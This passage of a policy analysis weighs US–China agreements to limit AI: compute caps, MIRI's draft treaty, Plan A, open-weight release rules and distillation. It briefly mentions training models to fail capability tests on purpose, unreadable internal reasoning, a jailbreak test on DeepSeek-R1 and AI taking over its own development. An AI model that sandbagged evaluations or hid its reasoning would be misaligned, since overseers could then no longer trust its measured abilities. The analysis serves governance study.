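Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 chip can carry out up to 989 trillion of these a second. If a developer achieved 40% of that speed and trained one model for 90 days on Colossus 2, which has roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents, the run would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The same run at Huawei's Horinger site would take about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fourteenth as much. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would cut the American run by 72% but allow the Chinese run to quadruple in size.

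A developer could stay under such a cap by training a model in stages and declaring each stage as a separate run. It could also distil an existing larger model, and so benefit from compute that the cap does not count. Distillation would help Chinese developers more, because the strongest models they could learn from are American. Applying the cap to the total compute used to train a model could close some of these gaps, but inspectors would then need a reliable history of every model.

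A common ceiling on chips would also restrain the United States first, since it has about 75% of total performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), compared with China's 15%. But training runs can grow even when the number of chips does not. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2-fold a year, but that labs may still increase the compute in their training runs fivefold a year. The remaining factor of about 2.3 must come from longer runs or from using more of the stock for a single model. A lab with a frozen stock could increase its training compute in the same ways for a while.

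A national cap would leave labs even more room to grow, because they could take over chips that other companies use for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* suggests that the top labs may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. This would favour the United States, whose cloud companies have far more chips than China's to transfer to labs.

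A cap can also be set too high to constrain developers. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a developer needs to build its next cluster. Current trends point to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but these delays would postpone it to about 2035. If negotiators set a cap by extending the current trend, developers might not reach it for years.

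### Keeping most compute for customers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, favours limits on how companies divide their compute. One version would require them to use 80% to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarised an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, list the rule among the smaller steps that governments could take before a large agreement. The rule does not need a common cap on total compute, so the United States could keep its larger stock.

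A company with 100 units of compute that split them about evenly between research and users, as OpenAI did in 2025, would have to cut its research compute from 50 units to 20. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's main scenario, its research would slow by 37%. A smaller company using 8 of its 10 units for research would have to cut that to 2, which would slow its research by half.

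Chinese developers may be closer to the smaller company's position, partly because other companies can run their open-weight models. A developer may therefore have many users but too little paying work to fill 80% of its own compute. It would have to leave chips idle, find more customers or persuade inspectors to count the users it serves indirectly.

The rule would also weaken as companies bought more chips. If a company's chip stock grew by a factor of 2.2 each year, 20% of the stock would provide as much research compute after 14 months as 50% did at the start. Unless the stock were also capped, the rule would delay a lab growing at that rate by little more than a year.

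Inspectors would have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers. In August, Kokotajlo told the legal affairs site Lawfare that companies could keep the two in separate data centres. Limiting the speed of the connections between chips would make the customer data centres very inefficient for training. But developers also use finished models to write training data for new ones, which needs much less communication between chips than training does. A company could do part of its research in a customer data centre and record the work as a service to one of its own subsidiaries.

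### Limiting what a model can do

A cap on capability would restrain developers regardless of how many chips they had or how efficiently they used them. A cap at the level of today's best American model would amount to a catch-up pause. A cap only on particular dangerous capabilities, such as attacking computer networks, would be easier to reconcile with Gao Wen's insistence on development.

Nobody can measure a model's capability until a developer has trained it. By then, a dangerous model would already exist, and someone could steal it or use it in secret. Developers could also cheat on a capability test by submitting a weaker version, training the model to fail selected tasks, or waiting until after the test to add tools that make it more capable.

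Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would have preferred to limit capability. They chose to limit training compute because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, while nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

### MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), published for MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join.

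| Training run | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Any training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as further training. A developer therefore could not avoid the main limit by starting from an old model, though it could make modest changes to one. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers. To prevent developers from using this as a loophole, the draft would have inspectors count the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever was higher.

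For a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to disclose its code, its training data and its estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both be present at the site, and either could refuse approval. Reviewing these runs could be a lot of work, because MIRI's monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP. Even at a threshold ten times higher, Epoch AI warns that the total number of published models could easily be four times its projections, which count publicly announced notable models.

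Scher and colleagues would also require owners to keep any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few individuals. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work together over a network. A cluster of 16 running at 40% of full speed would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

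A hundred such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. They would break the rule, but inspectors might have trouble finding them if each looked like an ordinary small business. Slow connections between clusters make such training difficult. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. That is less reassuring under a limit as low as MIRI's, because if a frontier model takes 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1% of that is 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

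Better methods would gradually make limits on hardware less effective. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over capability, inspectors would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. By the third year, a single H100 would exceed the limit. A sudden discovery could weaken the limits faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress.

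The draft therefore bans research that would advance general AI or make the agreement harder to verify. Runs in the monitored range could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. They still call restricting research unwelcome and defend it only as necessary.

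### How far training already exceeds MIRI's limits

Public data on training compute are incomplete, especially for closed models. Scher and colleagues estimate the training compute of one well-known open-weight model from each country, DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from the United States. Neither estimate shows how large a training run each country could carry out now, so the table also includes the hypothetical 90-day runs at Horinger and Colossus 2.

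| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of the 10²⁴ ban | Multiple of the 10²² monitoring threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 400 |
| gpt-oss-120B (United States) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 500 |
| 90 days at Horinger (China) | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 250 | 25,000 |
| 90 days at Colossus 2 (United States) | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 3,600 | 360,000 |

America's Colossus 2 data centre could reach the banned level in about 36 minutes and China's Horinger in just under nine hours, so an American developer would have to shrink its largest possible run by 14 times as much as a Chinese developer would. The Chinese figure is uncertain, because Huawei's chips may achieve less than 40% of their full speed in practice and Chinese developers may use larger clusters abroad. The two published models are almost the same size, so comparing them instead of the data centres makes the ban seem about equally restrictive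 for each country.

At such a low limit, the American advantage in chips would hardly matter for training. About 325 H100-equivalents could complete the largest permitted run in 90 days, and many Chinese companies have that many. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that inspections could leak sensitive information. American labs would have more to lose from a leak.

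The United States would keep some of its advantage at first, because the draft allows companies to keep running existing models and American labs could go on selling their better ones. But those labs could not use their larger clusters to extend the lead. If the research ban failed and methods kept improving threefold each year, a run at the legal limit would match the effective size of DeepSeek-R1's training run in about 15 months. Matching the 90-day run at Colossus 2 would take about seven and a half years.

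Arms-control treaties offer some precedent for setting a numerical limit below what the parties can already do. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons underground. This hindered the development of very large warheads but allowed both countries to keep testing smaller ones. MIRI's limit would be much stricter, because it would rule out the work that the leading AI companies depend on. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign the full agreement, and propose reaching it in stages.

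### Plan A's growing hardware and slower software

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would let the world's compute keep growing but slow improvements in software, so that more of the progress came from larger machines. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments act just before AI can take over its own development. Superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

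In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 describes a sequence that would begin with each country declaring its computing infrastructure. Training would then stop everywhere, probably with equipment to check that data centres are only running finished models. After long negotiations, training would resume on condition that companies published their research.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, describes how the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and use sales records and other evidence to find the old ones. The AI Futures Project thinks they could locate 98.5%. Almost all of the world's AI chips would then go to data centres that both sides could audit. A ceiling would limit the capability of new models, and the two countries would raise it at the same time and by the same amount.

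Companies would publish how they trained their models, but their customers' conversations would stay private. Publishing research would help outsiders spot dangerous work. It would also reduce a company's reason to race for new methods, because its competitors could copy them. Governments would then decide which published methods were too dangerous to use.

Even Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, accepts that relying on hardware has a safety advantage. A developer with plenty of compute can use a large model that reasons in text people can read and check, while one short of compute has more reason to adopt efficient designs whose internal reasoning nobody can read.

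Plan A lets each side disable the other's new data centres, to keep the new hardware out of a race if the deal collapsed. The chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working, and both governments would have switches to destroy them. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its in Canada. In a conflict, each country could easily seize the other's chips, so the owner would probably destroy them first. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

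In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought researcher Davidson reports that under the plan, the world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the world had 100 units before the deal, it would have about a million in 2040.

| | Share before the deal | Share in 2040 | Units before the deal | Units in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | 80 | 350,000 |
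| China | 8% | 20% | 8 | 200,000 |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% | 12 | 450,000 |

The American stock would grow more than 4,000-fold and the Chinese stock 25,000-fold. The ratio between them would fall from 10:1 to 1.75:1. Each country would also keep a reserve that the other could not destroy, equal to its stock before the deal. If both sides disabled everything else, the shares would return to the old 80%, 8% and 12%.

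### What happens to the extra chips if the deal fails

Davidson compares the new chips to dry tinder piled up near a fire. He worries that they would speed up an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that recursive self-improvement could bring. By his reading of the AI Futures Project's estimates, ten times as much compute makes the explosion about five times as fast.

A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so the explosion would be 5 × 5, or 25, times as fast. A ten-thousandfold increase is four, so it would be 625 times as fast. If the explosion would have taken a year with the original chips, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo used a smaller effect when he replied to the objection on Lawfare, guessing that ten times as much compute would make research about three times as fast. That is close to the square-root rule in Gan's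 model.

| Deal collapses in | Growth in compute | Duration at Davidson's rate | Duration at Kokotajlo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About 15 days | About 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours | About 4.5 days |

Even the slower rate leaves governments little time to respond. But both calculations assume that compute can speed up every part of the work. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a reader objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time. For example, extra chips cannot shorten an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. The 14-hour figure is therefore better read as a warning about the direction of the risk than as a forecast.

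Two other changes would add to the danger. Companies would already have published methods that governments later banned, so a country that broke the deal could adopt them all immediately. Many more companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an explosion. If one government suspected another of preparing to start one, it would be tempted to go first.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would be without a deal. If an ordinary race were 99% likely to end in human extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. If the risk were only 10%, perhaps because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

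Kokotajlo's main answer is the power to destroy the new data centres. He told Lawfare that this was a fail-safe and that Plan A could work without it, though with more risk. If the deal broke down, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway. Built-in switches would let them remove the chips with less risk of starting a world war.

Davidson doubts that governments would use the switches in time. They might need days to detect a violation and more days to agree on a response, while the country that broke the deal copied its best models to a safe place. Destroying the chips would also hurt the country that had kept its word. If the United States cheated in 2040, China disabled the American data centres and the United States retaliated, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Its leaders might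 prefer to race. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could quickly replace the lost data centres and would by then make up most of the physical economy.

To remove the hesitation, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would be hard to reconcile with the Shenzhen understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions.

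A critic of the plan argues in the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that China might also destroy everyone's compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety, if its economy depended less on chips than the American one. A violation would also be much harder to recognize than a missile on a radar screen, because experts would have to judge whether new research was dangerous.

### Near parity and the bargaining problem

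Davidson's other objection is that Plan A would bring China close to parity with the United States. China would gain compute and learn from published American methods. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would be much better placed to win a race than it is now. Destroying them would restore the old ratio of chips, but China would keep what it had learned about algorithms and probably about chip design. Given China's industrial strength, Davidson thinks it could plausibly end up dominant, and he fears that this would lead to a single global dictator. He still believes that Plan A would reduce the risk of AI taking control by more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

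Kokotajlo sees a more equal distribution as one of the plan's purposes. He argues that if all the leading companies are in one country, its government could nationalise them and place the technology under one person's control. A more equal distribution would address Davidson's worry about concentrated power, but only if China is one of several strong countries and not the new leader. It would not satisfy Bessent, who wants the American lead to last.

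The Astral Codex Ten contributor expects China to accept an enforced tie because it is losing the race. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions that would attract Beijing, such as time to catch up, access to algorithms and a place near the frontier, would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Terms that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections would not solve this, because they help verify compliance but do not make the deal worthwhile for either country.

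Friedman also doubts it would be enough for Chinese leaders to understand how dangerous superintelligence could be. They might still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under shared rules. He adds that data centres built to be easy targets could tempt one side to strike first or to act on a false alarm.

Commentators quoted in TheZvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reached a similar conclusion. One thought China might accept equality in AI but not a permanent American advantage. TheZvi agreed that there might then be no terms both sides would accept, but pointed out that many agreements have looked impossible until governments signed them. If both governments came to see the danger as urgent, they could gain more from a deal than they lost in relative position.

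*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also questions whether China thinks it is losing. It puts the American lead in models at about eight months but lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. One of the plan's authors replied that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, it would have less reason to agree, but the United States would have more. This helps explain why either country might want a deal at some point, but it does not show that both would want one at the same time, unless they feared AI itself more than they feared each other.

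The AI Futures Project considers the plan unlikely. According to Friedman, its authors individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and in their analysis such an agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his one possible regret about the scenario was that nothing important happens in it before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation would make a deal more likely.

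Friedman would start with narrower commitments, such as notifications, limited access to declared civilian clusters and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. Either government could withdraw from these commitments if the other violated them. They would restrain AI far less than Plan A, but the governments could make them without first settling the final balance of power.

### Davidson's case for limiting hardware first

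Davidson's proposal reverses Plan A. Governments would first ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories, then let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Without a growing stockpile of chips, the deal's collapse would be less dangerous, and both sides could slow down or stop more easily.

A limit on hardware would also be easier to reverse. If better software turned out to produce models that nobody could trust, governments could allow more chips and return to larger models with readable reasoning. Changing in the other direction would be much harder, because companies that had built data centres worth trillions of dollars would resist any order to destroy them. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall, but this difference makes him lean towards limiting hardware first.

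Software has its own disadvantage, because a secret programme can copy a new method much more easily than it can acquire a new data centre. Davidson suggests strengthening security and favouring methods that work only with large amounts of compute. Companies could also design their software to run badly on chips other than their own.

Limiting hardware first would nearly freeze both countries' chip stocks, at a ratio of about seven to one in the United States' favor if it began now. This would ease Davidson's worry about Chinese parity and suit American officials much better than Plan A. Beijing would have to stop building the chip factories it hopes will end its dependence on foreign suppliers. A preference for methods that need a lot of compute would give the United States a further advantage.

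## Matching limits on open-weight and closed models

Governments could also limit what developers do with finished models, without restricting training. But a promise not to release strong models would mean different things to American and Chinese companies, because they release models in different ways.

An American lab that sells a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls. If customers find a way to make the model write attack code, the lab can patch the model, cut off those customers or withdraw it. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this to copies people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies keep working.

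Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, after which any government or criminal group can use it. The paper cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and the test shows only that one Chinese model had weak safeguards. But a model with strong safeguards could become just as compliant if someone removed them.

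### What Chinese developers would lose

Publishing weights helps a developer that is short of chips. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve their users and train their next models at the same time. If the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own chips, and the developer can keep more of its chips for research.

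Suppose a developer that publishes its weights has 10 units of compute. It uses 8 for research and 2 to serve customers, while outside companies run the model for its other users. After a ban on publishing weights, it might need 4 more units to serve those users itself. That would cut its research compute to 4 units and, under the square-root rule in Gan's model, slow its research by 29%. It could turn those users away, but reaching them is much of the reason it publishes. An American lab that has never published its weights would lose nothing under the same ban.

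Chinese start-ups also gain attention from open releases, which helps them raise money and hire. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. Downloads measure use only loosely, and Anthropic observes that businesses have adopted these models less than closed ones. Fudan University's commentary *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) suggests that developers who build products on Chinese models may also adopt Chinese tools and cloud services.

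Some Chinese companies depend on open release less than others. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai all have both closed and open models, and Anthropic thought in May that Chinese labs were starting to keep their best models closed. The evidence for that shift is mixed. According to HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, Baidu has moved the other way and openly released some of its flagship models, and Moonshot openly released Kimi K3 in July.

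### Fable, Mythos and Kimi K3

In June, the US government showed that it can have a closed model withdrawn worldwide. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations.

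Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the order could push users towards open models such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, because neither developers nor governments can control who runs them. A month later, Moonshot gave those users a stronger option, K3, which it launched on 15 July, releasing the full system on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 is one of the largest models a Chinese developer has released.

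*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes an argument in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should ban Chinese open models. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration considered acting against these models but met strong opposition from American technology companies. It took no action and exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary framework for frontier AI.

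As a result, American models face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do. OpenAI had to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, while Moonshot could offer K3 to anyone. American labs might therefore welcome a limit that also applied to their Chinese competitors. But American negotiators would be asking Beijing to restrict models that Washington has chosen not to restrict.

### The distillation dispute

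On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of running a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and switching its methods of access to avoid detection. He accepted that distillation can be legitimate but objected to doing it covertly, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that he presented no evidence that K3's training had included Fable's outputs.

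Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The dates are a weaker defence than they seem, because people outside Anthropic could already use Fable in June, before Anthropic cut them off. A developer can also add another model's outputs late in training without starting again. Neither point shows that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's outputs.

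Shen reported that several AI experts rejected the charge of theft because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Kratsios had also accused Moonshot of breaking the American labs' terms of service, which could be true even if the outputs have no copyright. The commentary from Fudan University treats chip controls and an earlier White House memorandum on distillation as part of an American effort to stop China from catching up.

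The dispute matters for a release pledge because customers can distil even a closed model. If American labs kept a new model to themselves, Chinese developers could not distil it, but the labs could still use it for their own research. A simple promise by both sides not to release new models could therefore lengthen the American lead.

### Signs of Chinese limits on open release

At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization on 17 July, two days after K3 launched, Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster disagrees, because openness was only the first of Xi's four points and the second was about keeping AI secure and controllable. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates to a 2017 government plan, before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that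 Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

In the weeks before the speech, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, according to sources quoted by The Straits Times. The restrictions might have applied only to future models. In May, legal experts at a roundtable had proposed a three-level system. Developers of basic open-source tools would file a notice, those with more advanced technology would undergo a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay off the public internet or inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that analysts thought a change in regulation could be imminent.

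Companies warned regulators against tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The draft that the Chinese ministries published on 16 October was much milder than the roundtable's proposal. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports, with the stated aim of preventing loss of control and improper proliferation, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

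*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) relays details of the draft that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster later gave. The draft's limits for large models are 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten most capable. K3 exceeds the parameter limit. But the authorities would license open-source exports automatically, and already public technology would fall outside the rules. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and received permission to publish models and license them abroad.

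The draft also excludes access through apps, websites and APIs (the connections that let other software use a model). In June, the US Commerce Department had treated access to Fable as an export. The two governments would have to agree on what "release" covers before they could promise not to release a model.

With these exemptions, the draft would do more to keep proprietary Chinese technology in China than to stop dangerous open models from spreading worldwide. As a partial exception, it would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). It is unclear how these rules would apply to a general model that can do both. Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model within days of the proposal.

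No public evidence so far shows that Beijing has stopped an open release, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Officials could later turn registration into a review. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could change their minds about open releases. He considers a threat from dissidents less likely, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware.

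### One threshold for any release

The two governments could forbid the release of any model that passes an agreed test of dangerous ability, for example by completing more than 50 of 100 hacking tasks. They would have to decide whether to test models with their safeguards on or off.

| Model | Tasks completed with safeguards | Tasks completed without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| American closed model | 20 | 80 |
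| Chinese open-weight model | 20 | 60 |

If the testers leave the safeguards on, both companies may release their models, but anyone who downloads the Chinese model can remove its safeguards and use it to complete 60 tasks. If the testers switch the safeguards off, neither company may release its model, even though the American company might have been able to sell its model safely.

The most realistic test would keep the safeguards on for closed models and switch them off for open ones. The American company could then sell the stronger model, while the Chinese company could not publish the weaker one. Chinese negotiators would probably call this discrimination. American negotiators could reply that the Chinese company is free to sell access too, but it may not have enough chips to serve many customers. The reply also depends on the closed model's safeguards working and nobody stealing its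 weights.

A breach by an open-weight developer would be easy to prove, because anyone could download the model and repeat the test. A closed model is harder to check from outside, since its developer can change it without telling anyone.

The threshold should cover a few specific dangers. A limit on parameters, like the one in China's draft, would let a developer shrink its model slightly and publish it. A ban on releasing the world's ten most capable models would always block ten models, however safe, and would allow each one's release once enough rivals had overtaken it. A threshold for hacking ability looks like the easiest place to start, because China's draft already singles out malicious code and American officials have restricted Mythos.

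The immediate burden on China may also be small. Webster notes that an American and British government assessment found recent Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities, so a threshold near the American level would not restrict them for now. It would restrict American labs first, unless their safeguards kept their models below the limit.

### A delay before publishing weights

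The governments could instead let developers sell access to a model immediately but make them wait before publishing its weights. Moonshot waited 12 days before publishing K3's. A six-month wait would give software companies time to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their code before attackers could run it freely.

If the best Chinese model is seven months behind the best American one at launch and both sides keep advancing at the same pace, a six-month wait before releasing its weights would leave them 13 months behind when they came out. At its usual release pace, Moonshot would publish each model's weights at about the time the next model was ready. Until then, it would have to serve all of the model's users itself, which has become harder since the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips.

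A six-month delay on publishing weights would not restrict American labs that never publish them, so China would probably ask for another concession in return. If a model were still dangerous when the delay ended, its weights would become public anyway, unless the pledge also set a capability threshold.

A breach would be public as soon as the weights appeared online, but the two sides could disagree about who had posted them, since the developer might blame a thief. Chinese officials have discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, which would help show that a leak was not government policy. The waiting period should start on the first day of public sale rather than at the end of training, which a developer could easily backdate.

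### Testing by both sides before release

Each side could also test the other's models before release. The Center for American Progress reports that in late summer China's state broadcaster published two conditions for talks on AI. It said the United States should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition and prove that any rules also bind American companies. The broadcaster wanted American labs to face investigation and outside audits before Washington asked China to restrict releases. The think tank considers the second condition mostly met because the US government has already held back American models.

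Testing would burden the American side more. A Chinese developer about to publish its weights loses little by sharing them with American testers a month early. An American lab would be giving Chinese testers access to a model it wants to keep closed, and they could use the model's answers for distillation. Under an order like the one on Mythos, the lab would also need a licence to give them access.

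The lab could reduce the risk by allowing only a fixed number of questions, all asked on its own premises. Alternatively, each country could run an agreed set of tests on its own models and share the results. Chinese officials might consider this inadequate, because they would have to accept American results for models they could not examine, while American officials could later check Chinese results by downloading the published weights.

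Testers could record a digital fingerprint of the weights they had examined. If the developer then published a file with a different fingerprint, it would have to explain what had changed. Even if the fingerprints matched, the test results could be wrong, and users might later discover abilities the testers had missed. The two governments would then have to decide whether the cause was cheating or a poor test.

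### Internal use in exchange for publication

None of these rules would stop an American lab from using a model it had not released. China could therefore offer to limit publication if the United States limited internal use. The AI Futures Project's list of near-term policies includes limiting the gap between the models companies use internally and those they offer to everyone else. Although it is a critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* favors this idea because it would prevent AI companies and governments from having far better AI than the public.

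Suppose the best public American model is seven months ahead of China's best, and American labs have internal models another four months ahead. If the labs could use only released models for research, their lead in research tools would shrink from 11 months to seven. If Chinese developers waited six months to publish their weights in exchange, they would lose six months of reach among users but could still use their newest models themselves. American officials would probably consider this a bad trade, particularly if they expect AI to take over more of the research.

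The rule could also be dangerous, because a lab that wanted to use its new model for research could comply by releasing it before finishing the safety tests. The governments would have to let labs test unreleased models but ban them from using those models to develop successors, even though the same experiment can serve both purposes. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so the limit on internal use should apply to labs in both countries.

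The two sides would also face different risks from cheating. If a Chinese company published weights too early, the United States would know almost immediately but could not undo it. If an American lab secretly used an unreleased model, the US government could order the lab to stop, but the evidence would be in the lab's records and what its employees knew. China would therefore want inspections before accepting this exchange.

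### Open weights and concentration of power

Supporters of open weights argue that open models prevent a few companies and governments from controlling powerful AI. The Fable order is an example of what worries them. A single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to cut off users worldwide. Those users could have kept using a model they had downloaded.

But few people could run the largest open models on their own. If each of K3's parameters takes half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as 18 H100 chips have. MIRI's draft treaty would let an owner keep up to 16 of these chips outside a monitored facility. Webster estimates that running the most capable models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. Open weights therefore spread control mainly to companies, universities and governments, which is still a far larger group than the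 leading labs.

People who want limits reply that open weights also empower attackers. According to Fudan University, both governments can accept Bessent's aim of keeping the strongest models from non-state actors. But taken literally, that aim would rule out publishing the weights of any model strong enough to worry the two governments, and most of the burden would fall on China.

Plan A would ban new advanced open-weight models. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that people would then have to use AI on computers that governments can monitor. Under the plan, services that guarantee not to keep customers' data could use at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Services with a weaker guarantee could use up to 100 million, and those with no such guarantee up to 100 billion. The critic fears that governments would drop even these protections, because the plan has no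 way to enforce them.

One of Plan A's authors replied that it "would still work OK without the open-weights ban" and with much more private use. He also argued that the plan would spread power in other ways, by giving more companies and countries frontier AI and letting the public see how developers train it. Another commenter doubted that power would stay spread out, since the governments and companies running the plan would gain by keeping it for themselves. Customers of a closed service could switch to a competitor if one company cut them off, but not if the governments agreed to exclude them everywhere.

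Letting developers keep publishing open-weight models seems a reasonable concession, because Plan A would put almost all AI chips in data centres that both sides could audit, and most large open models would have to run there. It would also make the plan easier for China to accept, since Chinese developers could continue to release their models. The remaining danger would come from models small enough to run on the few chips that inspectors had not found.

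## Making the pledge bind developers in both countries

Governments would sign a reciprocal pledge, but companies own most of the chips that could be used to break it. Suppose both countries accept a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP per training run. With chips working at 40% of full speed, a run using all of Colossus 2 in Tennessee would pass the cap in about 25 days, and a run using all of Horinger would pass it in about a year. If the operator of Colossus 2 ignored the cap and the US government needed 60 days to get a court order, the run would reach 2.4 times the cap before it stopped.

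Chinese officials could probably stop a training run that broke the pledge sooner than American officials could. They could also order one sooner, and the engineers who worked on it would have fewer ways to object in public. Tight control therefore makes a company less likely to break the pledge against the state's wishes, but it also makes it easier for the state to break the pledge in secret. In the United States, courts, reporters and employees make a large programme harder to hide, but the government might not learn in time that a company had broken the pledge.

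### What Washington can order

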